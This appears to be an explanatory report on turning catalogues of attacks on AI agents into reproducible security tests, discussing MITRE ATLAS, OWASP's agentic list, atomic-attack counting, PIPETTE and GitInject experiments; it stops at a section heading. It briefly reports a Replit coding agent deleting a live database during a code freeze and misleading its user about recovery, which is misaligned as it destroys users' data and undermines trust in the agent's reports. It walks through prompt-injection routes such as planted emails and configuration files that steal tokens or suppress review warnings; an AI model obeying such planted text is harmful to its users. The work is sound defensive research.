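# Turning a catalogue of attacks on AI agents into reproducible security tests

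## AI agents, the attacks on them, and the catalogues that list those attacks

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can take actions, such as moving a meeting in a calendar, as well as write text. People now use agents to write and run code, sort mail and browse the web, and most of these jobs give outsiders a way to get the model to read text they wrote. Security researchers collect the known ways of exploiting this in public catalogues, and some entries include working demonstrations. The catalogues mostly lack repeatable tests that a second team could run on another agent, or on the same agent a month later, to get a number worth comparing with the first.

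### How an agent works, and why it is attackable

An agent works in a loop. The model reads its context, which is all the text it currently has as input, including the user's request, and plans a next step. If the step needs a tool, the model writes a tool call, a short structured message with the tool's name and arguments. Other software runs the call and adds the result to the context. The loop then repeats until the job is done or something stops it.

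The software around the model is called the harness. It supplies the context, runs the tool calls and sets the permissions, such as which folders the agent may open and which actions the user must approve first. The model only produces text. Whether a line of that text deletes a file depends on the harness, so the same model can be fairly harmless in one product and dangerous in another.

Many harnesses get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools. According to *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (King, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a tool server first returns a list of its tools, each with a name, a plain-language description and an input and output format. The agent then calls a tool by name, with arguments it builds from the user's request and that list. Text written by a third party can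 therefore enter the agent's context before any work starts. The paper puts the number of third-party MCP servers at over 20,000 in mid-2026. Harnesses also have built-in tools, such as a command shell, a web fetcher, and memory files that carry notes from one session to the next. An agent with all these tools can do roughly what its user could do at the keyboard.

Prompt injection is text that an attacker plants and an agent treats as an instruction. It is indirect when it arrives in content the agent reads while working, such as a web page or a support ticket. In *Artificial intelligence prompt injection*, the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre traces the weakness to the way many systems process instructions and data together, so that a model may follow text it was only supposed to analyse.

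Steering an agent is a security problem rather than a nuisance because whoever does it can use the agent's credentials and other access without stealing a password. An agent that queries a database, for example, needs a key to the database. According to *ATLAS* (2026), a catalogue from the American non-profit MITRE, people often leave such keys in poorly protected configuration files because it is convenient. MITRE adds that agents commonly have more permissions than standard user accounts, and that some have tools their users cannot reach directly.

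### One mail, from planted text to unwanted action

An assistant that summarises new mail every morning might have one tool for reading the inbox and another for sending mail, with a harness that lets it use both without asking. An attacker with no password and no access to the company's network can still send a message to that inbox, as anyone can.

The attacker sends an email that looks ordinary but contains an instruction for the assistant to forward some of the user's other mail to an outside address. Nothing happens until the next morning, when the user asks for the mail summary and the harness adds the new messages, including the attacker's, to the model's context. The model treats the passage as an instruction and writes a call to the sending tool. The harness allows the call because the agent has permission to send mail, and the mail goes out. The model then finishes the summary,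 which may be perfectly good. King and colleagues stress that in their own scenarios, too, the user asks for legitimate work and receives it, so there is little to notice.

The example is invented, but it follows a real pattern. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, a guide from the security vendor Cycode, describes a 2025 case in which a single email extracted corporate data from Microsoft 365 Copilot without anyone clicking on anything.

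The chain can also break in several places. A spam filter might drop the message. The model might report the odd passage to the user and continue with its task. The harness might ask for confirmation before sending, or the sending tool might refuse unknown addresses. The attack fails in all four cases, but the model stops it only in the second. A test that records only whether the attack worked therefore gives little information.

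### A catalogue, a proof of concept and a benchmark

A catalogue lists techniques, which are general ways of attacking an agent that do not depend on the wording used or the product attacked. An entry for the mail attack would record what the attacker needs, what happens and what evidence exists.

A proof of concept demonstrates that a technique works against a specific version of a named product. It doesn't establish how often the technique works, since one success in one attempt and one success in five hundred can look the same in a write-up.

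A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed rule for scoring them, which people run on many agents to compare the results; AgentDojo is a well-known one for prompt injection. Benchmarks produce numbers, but only about the attacks their makers chose. King and colleagues checked eight earlier collections, most of them benchmarks, against the twelve kinds of attack behaviour in their own data, and none of the eight covered all twelve. (They drew up the twelve themselves, so the comparison was always going to favour their data. The gaps are still real.)

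### MITRE ATLAS

The most developed catalogue is ATLAS, short for Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems. MITRE (2023) bases it on observed attacks and on realistic demonstrations by red teams, who attack a system on its owner's behalf. It began in 2020 as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix and became ATLAS in 2021, according to *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, CyberDefenders' guide for security analysts.

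ATLAS has three main parts. The first is a set of sixteen tactics, which are the attacker's aims at each stage, such as getting in, staying in or taking data out. Fourteen of them come from MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems, and the two new ones are gaining access to a model and preparing an attack on it. The second part is the techniques, which are ways of achieving those aims. The security company Expel, in *What is MITRE ATLAS?*, counted 101 techniques and 77 sub-techniques in August 2026. Prompt injection, for instance, is divided into direct, indirect and triggered injection, the last of which waits for an event or user action. Each technique has a number, a description, tags for the kinds of system it applies to, and a maturity grade based on the evidence for it.

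ATLAS divides the mail attack into four entries. Planting the text through a public channel is AML.T0093, and the model accepting it is AML.T0051.001, indirect prompt injection. The call to the sending tool is AML.T0053, and the loss of the data is AML.T0086, exfiltration through a tool call. The last two describe the same event, since the call that sends the mail also leaks the data. This division helps defenders, because each entry suggests a different place to intervene, but it makes attacks harder to count.

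Case studies are the third part. A case study follows one incident or exercise from beginning to end and lists the techniques in it. MITRE (2026) published a set of four about OpenClaw, an open-source agent that acts across its users' systems, all dated within ten days:

- On January 25 a researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels open to the internet, and through them reached stored credentials and full control of the container the agent ran in.
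- On January 26 researchers showed that an add-on from a public registry, with an instruction hidden inside, could run code on the user's machine.
- On February 1 a researcher showed that one click on a malicious link could give an attacker the host machine.
- On February 3 the security company HiddenLayer used a web page to make the agent run a tool without approval and carry the attacker's instructions into later prompts.

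A case study has a date and a product, and sometimes a version. The one-click attack, for example, has its own number in the public register of software flaws, tied to particular versions of OpenClaw. A technique is supposed to apply beyond any one date, product or version. Prompt injection, tool invocation and changes to the agent's configuration recur across the four cases, and this recurrence is the reason to have techniques. MITRE also reports seven new techniques "unique to OpenClaw", which seems to conflict with that purpose.

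All four OpenClaw case studies came from researchers, and MITRE's definition of a case study includes demonstrations, so CyberDefenders is a bit generous in describing the case studies as real attacks on real systems. They are good evidence that an attack is possible but weak evidence that criminals use it.

### The OWASP list and AgentNull

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a volunteer community best known for its top-ten lists of software risks. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) announced a list for AI agents on December 9, 2025. It gives a named incident for six of the ten risks.

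| Code | Risk | Named incident |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 | Agent goal hijack | EchoLeak (the Copilot email case) |
| ASI02 | Tool misuse | Amazon Q |
| ASI03 | Identity and privilege abuse | none |
| ASI04 | Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | GitHub MCP exploit |
| ASI05 | Unexpected code execution | AutoGPT |
| ASI06 | Memory and context poisoning | Gemini memory attack |
| ASI07 | Insecure inter-agent communication | none |
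| ASI08 | Cascading failures | none |
| ASI09 | Human-agent trust exploitation | none |
| ASI10 | Rogue agents | Replit |

These are risks, which are defined more loosely than techniques. They include attacker actions, such as goal hijack, and consequences, such as cascading failures, which can have any cause. An agent can also go rogue without an attacker. In the Replit incident, by Cycode's account, a coding agent deleted a live database during a code freeze and then misled its user about whether the data could be recovered. The mail attack fits ASI01 and, because of the sending tool, ASI02 as well. The list is a sensible guide to what a company should worry about, but testing for a risk like "cascading failures" first requires choosing a particular system, a particular fault and a way to tell that the fault has spread.

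ThirdKeyAI's *AgentNull* (2025) is much smaller and comes closer to runnable code. It is a public repository containing a catalogue, with separate versions for people and security software, and a folder for each entry with instructions, code and sample input and output. Of its nineteen entries, eight concern MCP and agents in general, and the others cover memory, document retrieval, files and the waste of computing resources. AgentNull is interesting here because it pairs each entry with a demonstration that a sceptical reader can run.

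ThirdKeyAI marks three of the nineteen as theoretical. At least one demonstration can use a real language model on the user's own computer, but others work in a "simulation mode". If a script supplies the agent's replies, the demonstration illustrates the attack but doesn't show whether it would work on any model. The supporting literature is also uneven. For an attack that pushes safety instructions out of the context, the linked paper compares retrieval and fine-tuning, with a case study on agriculture. ThirdKeyAI opened the repository on May 28, 2025 and made the last recorded change nine days later. These limitations don't make the entries wrong, but including code with an entry isn't enough to test it.

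### From a list to a measurement

Ordinary computer security already has tests based on a catalogue of attacks. MITRE's older catalogue, ATT&CK, lists what attackers do to ordinary computers and networks. Its October 2026 release, described in MITRE's *Updates* (2026), has 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for business systems alone. ATT&CK doesn't include runnable tests, but in 2017 the security company Red Canary released *Atomic Red Team*, a library of small tests that each imitate an ATT&CK technique. Red Canary says that a test takes under five minutes and needs little setup. The tests have a structured format so that other software can run them automatically. Red Canary says their main purpose is to check whether a company's monitoring records the behaviour. This is easier than testing an agent, because the test carries out the behaviour itself and somebody then looks for the trace.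 In the mail attack, the behaviour happens only if the model complies, and it may comply on one occasion but not another.

MITRE has started on the same step for AI. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes the first scripts for imitating attacks, which start with prompt injection against company chatbots and let users choose the model. As of May 2026, a public release of the code was planned, but the code had not yet been released.

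*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tests agents as attackers by giving them 898 known software flaws to turn into working exploits. A high score on such a test shows that an agent is a capable attacker, not that it is hard to hijack.

King and colleagues had to define what they were counting before they could count it. Their unit is the session, one run of one prompt in a fresh container, from start to shutdown. A session counts as malicious only if they had planted an attack and their sensors then recorded its effect, so a session in which the agent never touched the planted material does not count. The four ATLAS entries for the mail attack can't yet be used to measure anything, because they don't specify which model reads the mail, whether the harness asks before sending, how many times to try, or whether a message that the agent drafts but never sends is a success.

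## Deciding what counts as one technique

The number of tests a catalogue needs depends on which attacks count as the same attack. The mail attack is one event to the person whose mail leaks, but it is four entries in ATLAS and two risks on the OWASP list. All of these counts are valid, so a statement like "we tested 40 techniques" means little to a reader who doesn't know what was counted as one technique.

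*A Graph-Based Approach for Mapping Kernel-Level Telemetry to MITRE ATT&CK* (2026) describes the levels ATT&CK uses for ordinary computer security. A technique can have sub-techniques, which are more specific variants, and each of these can have procedures, which are concrete implementations such as a particular sequence of commands. Closely related techniques often use the same low-level operations, so the paper calls it "inherently ambiguous" to assign an action seen in isolation to one technique. The problem is worse for agents. A call that sends an email looks the same in a log whether the user, a malicious web page or a poisoned memory caused it.

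### A rule for splitting and merging

The most explicit rule for agents comes from Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, a review of published attacks. They call their unit the atomic attack. Two observations are different atomic attacks if the causal mechanism or the attack surface materially differs. They are also different if a difference in one of these properties makes the attack a different process:

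- the access an attacker needs beforehand, such as control of a web page
- the delivery channel that carries the content to the agent
- the insertion point, where the content enters the agent's workflow
- the activation condition, the event that makes the attack take effect
- a target the attack can't do without, such as long-term memory

Differences only in terminology, wording, victim model, experimental set-up, objective or impact are not enough.

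Truong-Le and colleagues would merge the mail attack with a version in which the same instruction sits in a shared document that the assistant summarises. They treat instructions that arrive by web page, email, document or tool output as potentially one mechanism, provided they exploit the same confusion between instructions and data. Delivery is on the list, but a new channel matters only if it changes how the attack works, and in both versions the agent reads text during a task and acts on it. A version that deletes mail instead of forwarding it would also be merged, because only the objective and the impact are new.

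One malicious add-on from a public registry might contain a hidden instruction that the model reads and follows, as in MITRE's OpenClaw case study of January 26. Another might contain code that runs when the user installs it. The attacker has the same access and uses the same channel in both cases, and may steal the same credentials. Truong-Le and colleagues count these as two techniques because the first needs the model to follow text and the second doesn't need the model at all. This split makes sense, since a model that ignores planted instructions stops the first attack but not the second, and a single test for "malicious add-ons" would mix the two results.

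Timing can also require splitting one technique into two. Suppose the planted email gets the assistant to save a note to its memory, and the note redirects the assistant a week later. The attacker still only needs to send an email, but the activation condition has changed and the attack now depends on memory. A test that ends with the first session would record the attack as failed.

This rule combines the four ATLAS entries for the mail attack into one attack, since passing through several stages doesn't justify a split. ATLAS entries are closer to steps within an atomic attack, which is closer to a whole route from planted content to effect. The route is the better unit for a runnable test because the test has to begin with something planted and end with something observable.

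The weak point of the rule is the word "materially". Two careful people can apply the rule to the same paper and disagree about whether a difference is material.

### 284 attacks in eight classes

Truong-Le and colleagues screened 186 candidate sources, with a cutoff in July 2026, and kept 98, including peer-reviewed papers, preprints, security advisories and incident reports. They ended up with 284 atomic attacks and assigned each to exactly one class according to its decisive mechanism. Each attack therefore appears in only one row of the table below, though a source can appear in several.

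| Class | Atomic attacks | Sources |
|---|---|---|
| Tool, MCP and action-layer attacks | 70 | 21 |
| Prompt injection and action hijacking | 57 | 38 |
| Agent skills and supply chain | 51 | 17 |
| Poisoning of memory and retrieved documents | 34 | 21 |
| Computer-use and coding-agent attacks | 24 | 10 |
| Backdoors and trigger-conditioned compromise | 19 | 14 |
| Multi-agent attacks | 18 | 12 |
| Manipulation of goals, tasks and plans | 11 | 4 |

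Attacks on tools rank first by number of attacks, and prompt injection ranks first by number of sources. Truong-Le and colleagues state that their counts describe the literature, not prevalence or severity, so neither ranking measures what criminals do.

Even as a count of techniques, 284 may be too high. In the prompt injection class, 56 of the 57 attacks work through the way the agent interprets context or follows instructions, and 52 take effect when the agent processes the attacker's content. If the same attack delivered by email, web page or document can count as one, 57 seems a little high. The records appear to be numbered by source (a retrieval-poisoning attack called AgentPoison is F031-A01), which suggests that the reviewers merged attacks more readily within a source than across sources. If so, the total partly reflects how often researchers reported similar attacks.

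The separate fields for insertion and activation are probably more useful to a test builder than the totals. The most common pair, with 33 attacks, is content that enters through a tool's description and takes effect when the agent selects or calls a tool. In the memory and retrieval class, 31 of 34 attacks wait until the agent recalls or retrieves the poisoned content. (All 19 backdoors activate on a trigger, but that is more or less what the word means.)

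### What two coders agreed on

Truong-Le and colleagues had two people code the sources independently before a resolver settled the differences. One coder recorded 280 attacks and the other 251. Of the 367 distinct identifiers across both lists, only 164 (45%) appeared in both. Both coders had assigned a class to 159 of the shared records, and they chose the same class for 125 of those (78.62%, kappa = 0.75).

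Kappa is a measure of agreement that corrects for luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the coders would match if each assigned classes at random, using each class as often as they actually did. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Chance agreement here, calculated from the published figures, was about 15%. The coders could therefore have beaten chance by at most 85 percentage points, and they beat it by about 64.

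The correction for chance agreement matters most when nearly every answer is the same. The coders agreed on whether a source had an empirical component for 97 of 98 sources (98.98%), yet kappa was close to 0. This would happen if one coder answered "yes" for all 98 sources and the other for 97. The agreement expected by chance would then also be 97 in 98, so the coders would have shown no ability to tell the sources apart.

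Truong-Le and colleagues report a respectable kappa of 0.75 on eight classes, but they calculated it only on attacks that both coders had found and marked off in the same way. They say it doesn't show agreement on finding records or on splitting and merging them.

It makes sense that the coders agreed much more on labels than on what counts as one attack. A coder choosing a label looks at one described attack and picks from eight definitions, but a coder deciding what to record has to read a whole paper, with no list to pick from, and judge whether, say, five experiments are one attack or three. One such judgement can also cause several mismatches. If one coder writes a single record where the other writes three, at least two of the three have no match. The records that both coders found were also probably the clearer ones, so agreement on their labels looks better than it would be on the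 rest.

By a stricter measure, which requires both coders to have found an attack and given it the same class, they agreed on 125 of 367 attacks, or 34%. This is somewhat unfair, since a few shared records lacked a class from one coder, but it is closer to what a second team would experience if it started again from the papers. The final list has 83 fewer entries than the pooled identifiers, so the resolver made many of the decisions about what counted as a technique.

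Label disputes are easy to settle with a clear rule. In one case, a source described a backdoor that took effect while the agent was using a tool. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that somebody implants in advance and a trigger later activates. One coder classed the case as a tool attack and the other as a backdoor. The resolver chose backdoor because the class follows the cause of the compromise, not the stage at which the damage appears. Decisions to split or merge techniques depend more on the details of each case, so a catalogue should publish those decisions. Truong-Le and colleagues do this in their accompanying data, which will probably help the next team more than the kappa will.

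### One class or several labels

Assigning each attack to one class makes the class counts add up to the total, but an attack that fits two classes is then listed in only one. For example, an attacker might write instructions into the description of an MCP tool, and the model follows them. Most people would call this indirect prompt injection, but Truong-Le and colleagues put it in the tool class because they consider manipulation of the tool interface decisive. Someone who built a prompt injection test from the prompt injection class alone would miss this attack.

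*Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) draws on 66 studies to describe each attack in four parts, written T = ⟨S, B, P, A⟩. Each part can hold more than one label, which avoids having to choose just one. S is the affected surface, such as planning, memory or tools. B is the boundary the attack crosses, for example between agent and tool or between two agents. P is the security property it violates, such as confidentiality. A is the architecture in which researchers have tested it, from a single agent to several kinds of multi-agent system.

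In this scheme, the mail attack affects planning and tools, crosses the boundary between agent and tool, and violates both confidentiality and the integrity of the agent's goal and actions. Someone looking for either data leaks or tool misuse would find it.

Two of the worked examples involve attacks across the boundary between agents, but a single label would hide the different kinds of harm they do. In AiTM, an attacker redirects agents' behaviour by intercepting their messages so that they change their answers to multiple-choice questions. In MAMA, one agent breaches confidentiality by extracting fictitious personal details that only another agent was supposed to have. A chain of agents was particularly vulnerable in AiTM but generally among the less leaky arrangements in MAMA. Baek and colleagues rightly don't treat these results as contradictory, because the studies gave the attacker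 different powers and measured different things.

However, the scheme is poor for counting techniques because its categories overlap. Baek and colleagues list 32 threat families, and token theft appears under both abuse of credentials and failures of isolation. The labels in a row describe the whole family, so there may be no single attack that has all of them. The labels also omit the order of events, and a test builder needs to know whether memory was poisoned before or after the tool call.

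The two schemes differ less than they seem to, since Truong-Le and colleagues also record access, delivery, objective and impact in separate fields. A catalogue can give each entry one identity for counting and as many labels as people need to find it. Architecture should be one of those labels, because a result on a single agent may not hold for a group of agents.

### Threats on paper and threats with tests

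Listing a threat takes much less work than testing it. To see how far testing has progressed, Baek and colleagues selected 22 studies that carried out at least one concrete attack on an agent and publicly released material such as code, attack data or evaluation scripts. They also examined 11 benchmarks, but ten of these come from the same studies, so the benchmarks add little separate evidence.

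The tests mostly cover prompt injection, jailbreaks (inputs that get a model past its safety restrictions), memory poisoning and attacks through tools. Sixteen of the 22 studies use a single agent and six use several. Seven test a defence. Ten of the benchmarks cover only single agents. The taxonomy also includes attacks on human oversight, such as wearing down a supervisor with too many approval requests, and attacks that persist from one session to the next, but the studies provide much less evidence on either.

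Baek and colleagues repeatedly note that these gaps apply to the selected studies. The requirement for public material excludes work that companies keep private, and a company that sells agents has good reasons to test oversight without publishing the results. The restriction does little harm to a public collection of tests, which couldn't use private tests.

Benchmark sizes also can't be compared without knowing what each benchmark counts. One large red-teaming benchmark contains 1.8 million attacks. MCP Security Bench has 2,000 attack instances in 12 categories, and AgentLAB has 644 cases in five families. The first has almost a thousand times as many attacks as the second, but clearly not a thousand times as many techniques.

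MITRE grades evidence in another way. In September 2025 MITRE added a maturity field to the ATLAS data, with three grades:

- **Feasible:** someone has shown that the technique works in a research or academic setting.
- **Demonstrated:** it has worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic system that uses AI.
- **Realized:** a real attacker has used it in an incident.

Even the lowest grade requires that the technique has worked somewhere, so the three entries that ThirdKeyAI marks as theoretical in AgentNull would get no grade. The ATLAS website now lets users filter techniques by grade, which Cunningham and Dotter say can help them prioritize between emerging and mature threats.

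In its OpenClaw report, MITRE grades exfiltration through an agent's tools as realized. It grades escape from the agent's container to the host machine and destruction of data through a tool call as only demonstrated. MITRE says that every technique in the report had been demonstrated or realized elsewhere.

MITRE treats maturity as "a proxy for real-world likelihood", which goes too far because the grade reflects the best evidence anyone has reported. One incident at one company makes a technique "realized" for everyone, and the grade can hardly fall afterwards, even if vendors fix the weakness. More incidents fall under a broad technique than a narrow one, so merging two entries can raise the grade of an attack that no criminal has tried. The grades are a reasonable guide to which entries to test early, but they don't replace the tests. A realized technique may have no public test, while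 a merely feasible one has hundreds of test cases.

### Thousands of successes, a few strategies

Duplicates within a single entry also cause problems. Zorz (2026) reported in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Help Net Security, November 20, 2026) that agents retrained on a larger set of successful attacks became easier to hijack than agents retrained on a smaller set. The experiment comes from *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

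He et al. started with two published attack tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith. Each tool trains a language model to write injections by trial and error, rewarding it when an injection works. They ran both against two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-8B, on 560 pairs of a user's task and an attacker's task. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the pairs and RL-Hammer on 33.39%. PISmith collected 7,132 successful injections and RL-Hammer 4,282, so each tool averaged around 20 for every pair on which it succeeded.

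He and colleagues then retrained the models on each collection in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to copy correct actions. In reinforcement learning, it earns a reward for finishing the user's task without carrying out the attacker's. The test used 40 new task pairs from AgentDojo and three attacks that neither model had been trained on. One attack was fixed, and the other two were adaptive, with up to about 250 attempts per pair. The table shows how many of the 40 tasks were hijacked by whichever of the three attacks did best, converted from percentages. Its last column is for PIPETTE-Red, He and colleagues' own attack tool.

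| Model and retraining | RL-Hammer data | PISmith data | PIPETTE-Red data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama-8B, supervised fine-tuning | 6 | 8 | 2 |

PISmith's larger collection did worse in three of the four settings, which is the result that made the news. But only one of the four gaps is large. The other three are one or two tasks out of 40, and in one of them the larger collection did better. On Llama-8B the two collections were also nearly the same size (1,783 and 1,671 injections), so the comparison on that model hardly tests the effect of size. Zorz adds that the 40 pairs were chosen because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against an unprotected Qwen3-4B. The results support the claim that more successes don't guarantee a better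 defence, but not the claim that they make it worse.

The explanation from He and colleagues is that the tools repeat themselves. Once a tool finds a strategy that displaces the user's task, it can collect rewards by reusing that strategy on task after task. Both tools have safeguards against repetition, but these act on surface features of the text. RL-Hammer can reward low overlap in wording or distance between embeddings, which are numerical summaries of a text's meaning. Its developers reported that the tool earned this reward by changing capitalization and adding irrelevant text. PISmith rewards varied word choice but reduces that reward once its attacks succeed often enough.

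Comparing whole injection texts fails because the specific accounts, files or addresses they name dominate the comparison. Two injections can use the same strategy but share almost no words. One injection can also combine several strategies.

He and colleagues therefore measured strategies directly. A language model reads each successful injection and describes how it redirects the agent, leaving out the details of the task. Software turns the descriptions into vectors, the columns of a matrix X, and looks for a much smaller set of building blocks, the columns of a matrix D, that can reproduce them. It does this by minimising

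½‖X − DΓ‖² + α‖Γ‖₁

where Γ records how much of each building block goes into each description. The first term penalises poor reproduction, and the second penalises using many blocks at once, so each description ends up as a mixture of a few. To check whether the collection covers a new attack, the software finds the blocks that best reproduce its description, and a language model grades from 1 to 5 how well they explain the attack. Rescaled, the grade runs from 0 (a strategy missing from the collection) to 1 (fully covered).

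They rebuilt the set of blocks every 25 training steps and scored it on the fixed attack from the test. RL-Hammer's coverage levelled off near 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama-8B. PISmith's coverage stopped improving or declined after the second rebuild. PIPETTE-Red, which gets an extra reward for a working attack that its existing blocks explain badly, reached about 0.60 on Qwen3-4B and 0.77 on Llama-8B.

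The downward drift casts doubt on the measure. It must come from the method, because a collection that only grows can't lose strategies. He and colleagues suggest that repeated strategies crowd out rare ones when the software fits the blocks. They also trained PIPETTE-Red with the same kind of score they used to compare the tools, and they compared coverage on only one family of attacks. The hijacking results are better evidence. PIPETTE-Red's data gave the best defence in all four settings, but it was also the largest collection on both models, with 8,299 and 2,112 injections. This fits the idea that variety helps, but it doesn't separate variety from size. It does rule out the simple reading that a large collection is bad.

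The atomic-attack rule therefore isn't enough by itself for a catalogue. Under that rule, most of the thousands of injections in each set would count as one attack, since they share a mechanism and channel and differ in wording. That is right for counting entries, but a defence can stop one strategy and miss another within the same entry. The tests for an entry should therefore group its payloads by strategy and report the number of both.

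## Judging whether a proof of concept is valid

Before a team turns a published attack into a test, someone has to check that the demonstration shows what its author claims. A proof of concept is valid if a stated attacker, with stated access, caused a stated effect on a stated target. A valid proof of concept can still be trivial, and one that fails this check can still point to a real weakness that nobody has demonstrated properly.

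Much of the public argument about validity concerns GitHub, the website where many programmers keep their code. Anyone can usually open an issue (a bug report or request) or a pull request (a proposed change to the code) on a public project. Project owners can set up workflows, which are automated jobs that start when someone does this, and many workflows now include an agent that sorts issues or reviews changes. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) found about 30,300 workflow files that refer to Anthropic's Claude Code agent alone. Like the mail assistant, these agents read text from strangers while holding credentials that the strangers lack.

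GitInject is a framework that runs attacks in real but temporary GitHub projects. In July 2026 its developers argued in a post that most reported attacks on these workflows don't work in practice, and they set out what a disclosure should contain. (They have a stake in this, since live testing is what their framework offers.) Their checklist asks for:

- the exact model, harness and versions
- who can start the workflow, and with what privileges
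- what the agent sees, which credentials it holds and how far those reach
- the limits on the sandbox (the closed-off environment the agent runs in), the network and the file system
- the exact payload, with the effect somebody actually observed rather than the worst one imaginable
- the attempts that failed, and what stopped them

Baek and colleagues would add the model's settings, the initial contents of memory and the environment, how the agents are arranged if there are several, and a trace of the run, because the same model can behave differently on the same prompt when the memory or a tool's response changes. Neither list includes a control or a number of runs, though a good test needs both.

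### Five questions, in order

Together, the published conditions come down to five questions:

1. Could the assumed attacker reach the agent?
2. Does the report name the model, harness, versions, permissions and network limits?
3. Did anyone observe the effect from start to finish?
4. Did the attack cause the effect?
5. Does it happen again?

Asking the questions in this order saves work, because a "no" to an early one usually makes the later ones pointless. Isbarov and colleagues learned this from an attack that a language model had suggested to them, which targeted a workflow in which an agent repairs failing tests. The attacker's text would arrive in an error log, and the agent would then move a release label onto unreviewed code, so that anyone relying on the label would receive that code. The attack worked in all five runs from the project owner's account. When the change came from an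 outsider's copy of the project, however, the workflow never started, because GitHub leaves out a piece of information for such changes that this workflow checks for. The model had followed the payload, but only someone who could already write to the project could have used the attack, so Isbarov and colleagues dropped it.

The set-up matters because small differences can reverse a result. In the same experiments, OpenAI's gpt-5 complied with both of the attacks that arrived through a configuration file, and gpt-5.4 complied with neither. A report that names only "GPT" or "Codex" therefore can't be checked. Sandbox and network limits matter just as much. In one successful theft of an access token, simpler attempts had failed because the sandbox hid the token or the network rules blocked the outgoing request. The attempt that worked leaked the token through the project's own public comments.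 (The paper counts three failed attempts and the July post counts two, which is a small argument for writing them down at the time.)

"From start to finish" means from the moment the attacker plants something to the effect itself, as recorded by something other than the agent. An agent's own report can include actions it never took and omit ones it did. For changes on GitHub, Isbarov and colleagues checked GitHub's records rather than the agent's reply. They also separated what they observed from what they projected. One of their attacks makes the agent run up its owner's bill, and they estimated from measured usage and list prices that this costs up to $1.11 per pull request. They describe the $32 to $111 for a campaign of 100 pull requests as hypothetical because they never ran such a campaign.

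### How far the attack got

Even an effect that somebody observed can be a small one. Baek and colleagues distinguish three levels of success:

| Level | What the attack changes | In the mail attack |
|---|---|---|
| Model compromise | The model's response | The summary repeats a sentence the attacker wanted |
| Agent compromise | The agent's goal, state, plan or chosen action | The model writes a call to the sending tool |
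| System impact | A system, in a way that someone can verify and that is unauthorised, harmful or lasting | The mail reaches the outside address |

Suppose the model writes the call to the sending tool in eight runs out of ten, and the harness blocks six of those eight calls. The attack success rate is 80% for the agent and 20% for the whole system. The agent's rate is useful to someone choosing a model, and the system's rate to someone deciding whether the whole product is safe to use. A report that gives one rate without saying which it is can mislead both readers.

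Published benchmarks also differ in what they count as a successful attack. AgentDojo checks whether the agent carried out the attacker's task in its test environment. The AiTM study counted altered multiple-choice answers as success, without any action on an outside system. Papers can report either result as an attack success rate.

An attack doesn't always have to reach the last of the three levels to cause harm. In one of the GitInject attacks, a pull request contains a deliberate security flaw, together with instructions that lead the reviewing agent not to mention it. The agent's only job is to produce a review, so the changed response is already the harm, even if no system changes until somebody accepts the code. When Isbarov and colleagues removed the agents' ability to accept changes on their own, all four of their attacks on the agents' judgement still worked at the level of the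 review. A scorer that required a verified change to a system would have recorded all four as failures, so the success event for a reviewing agent has to be the missing warning.

### What a control adds

A missing warning is also weak evidence by itself, because models overlook flaws even when there is no attack. To show that the attack was responsible, a tester needs a control, a run that differs only in the part under test. Isbarov and colleagues ran the same review with and without the attacker's instructions, and Claude pointed out the flaw only in the run without them.

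Another kind of control keeps the instruction the same and changes the channel that delivers it. Coding agents commonly load a configuration file from the project, which contains the owner's standing instructions. An outsider's pull request can add or alter this file, and in the tested workflows the harness then loaded the outsider's version as if the owner had written it. Isbarov and colleagues used this to target the secret key that a Gemini agent uses to pay for its model. The instruction succeeded in 0/5 runs against each of three Gemini models when it was in the pull request's description, but in 5/5 when it was in the configuration file.

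Since the instruction was the same, the difference in results must come from how the harness and the model treat the two channels. Chance is a poor explanation, because if the channel made no difference and five of ten independent runs succeeded, all five successes would be configuration-file runs only about once in 252 times.

The pair also shows that a catalogue should record the weakness as one in the harness, which gives an outsider's file the owner's authority. From the success alone, a reader might classify the attack as prompt injection through pull requests and conclude that the model needs to treat their text with more caution. The control shows that the model was already cautious enough with the description.

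Isbarov and colleagues then repeated two attacks on Claude Code across three platforms: GitHub, its competitor GitLab, and Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The table shows the number of successes out of five runs.

| Attack | Channel | GitHub | GitLab | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressing a warning | Configuration file | 5/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 |
| Suppressing a warning | Pull request description | 0/5 | 0/5 | 1/5 |
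| Stealing an access token | Configuration file | 5/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 |
| Stealing an access token | Pull request description | 0/5 | 0/5 | 5/5 |

The controls showed that the theft on Hugging Face needs no configuration file, so the explanation for GitHub and GitLab doesn't apply there. Without the controls, the three platforms would have looked identical. Isbarov and colleagues suspect that the Hugging Face agent gives both channels the same authority, but this is only a hypothesis because they didn't look inside the agent.

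The result of a control also depends on the model. Seven of the nine models tested on GitHub complied with at least one configuration-file attack. With two attacks per model, these seven give fourteen model-attack pairs. In ten pairs, the attack worked through the file but not through the description, and in the other four it worked through both. A control therefore establishes the cause for one combination of model, harness and platform, and must be rerun when any of these changes.

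Controls matter most when the agent might do the same thing without the attack, such as approve bad code or give a wrong answer. An agent is very unlikely to publish a secret key by accident, so a plain run without the attacker's text is enough of a control for that attack and will rarely change the conclusion.

### Whether it recurs, and what companies pay for

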